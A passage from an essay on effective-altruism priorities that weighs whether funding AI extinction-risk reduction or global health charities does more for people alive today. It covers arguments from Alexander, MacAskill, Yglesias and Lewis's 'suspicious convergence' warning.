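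But donors face a smaller version of it every year. Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for $30 million. He thought that $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. The same amount would reduce it by only 0.3 in a million on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, and by about 2 in a million on the adjusted version of Denkenberger and colleagues' model. So whether the two views agree depends on how much the money reduces the risk.

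Lifland (2022) made a similar objection in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, arguing that putting existential risks ahead of both global health and smaller catastrophes may require concern for future people. One commenter guessed that after the first $1 billion, further donations would achieve 10 to 100 times less. If so, someone who counts only people alive today could easily prefer to fund mosquito nets.

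The journalist Matthew Yglesias defended the simpler argument in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*. He considers the factual claim that AI may soon cause human extinction controversial, but sees nothing controversial in wanting to prevent extinction if the claim is true. He also found the debate over priorities "a little bit fake", because he has only so many useful columns to write about AI, and writing them doesn't stop him from giving 10% of his subscription revenue to global health. That fairly describes a columnist's choices, but a donor with $1 million to give can't spend the same money on both causes.

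MacAskill worried more about what would happen if the facts changed, and called the agreement between near-term and long-term priorities "very fragile". If AI progress slowed, people who had joined AI safety work out of fear for their own lives might leave instead of working on the next danger. Others might decide that the chance of a very long and happy life was worth the risk, and try to speed AI up. He compared this with telling people to eat less meat for their health. They may replace beef with chicken, which could be worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to supply the same amount of meat.

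Rethink Priorities reported in 2024 that the public consistently liked "longtermism" less than other terms it tested. Reducing global catastrophic risks did fairly well, and specific causes such as AI safety generally did better than broad ideas such as longtermism. The comparison may have been unfair to longtermism, because its description was more abstract and mentioned effects hundreds or thousands of years away. Even so, the results suggest that advocates lose little support by first emphasizing the danger to people alive today. Advocates who care more about future people can honestly do this, as long as they don't overstate what the near-term argument shows.

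### Is the agreement suspicious?

In the 2016 essay *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis imagines a man who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend says she cares mainly about human welfare, he answers that the opera is best for that too. She should suspect that he likes opera and is looking for reasons to support it.

Her suspicion has a statistical basis. If 100 projects have unrelated scores on two standards, the project that comes first on one has only a 1 in 100 chance of coming first on the other. Correlation between the scores improves the odds, but usually not by enough to make it likely that the same project comes first on both. Fast runners tend to throw farther than slow ones, but the best sprinter is rarely the best discus thrower. An option that is very good on one standard is much more likely to be merely good on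 the other than very good.

This warning doesn't apply to two projects that lower the same risk of extinction over the same period. Their near-term and long-term scores both depend on how much they lower that risk, so both scores must rank the projects in the same order. The warning also doesn't count much against Shulman and Thornley's claim that many of the best measures against extinction also pass a cost-benefit test, because passing a test is much easier than ranking first.

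Lewis has noted that this suspicion does apply to the claim that AI safety is also the best way to save people alive today. That claim puts AI safety ahead of malaria charities, vaccination, preparations for food shortages and everything else a donor could fund. Lewis stresses that a biased person can still be right, so suspicion alone doesn't refute the claim. He recommends searching directly for what does best by the second standard, which here is saving living people. That means starting with all the ways to prevent deaths and asking people with no stake in AI safety to estimate what each would achieve.
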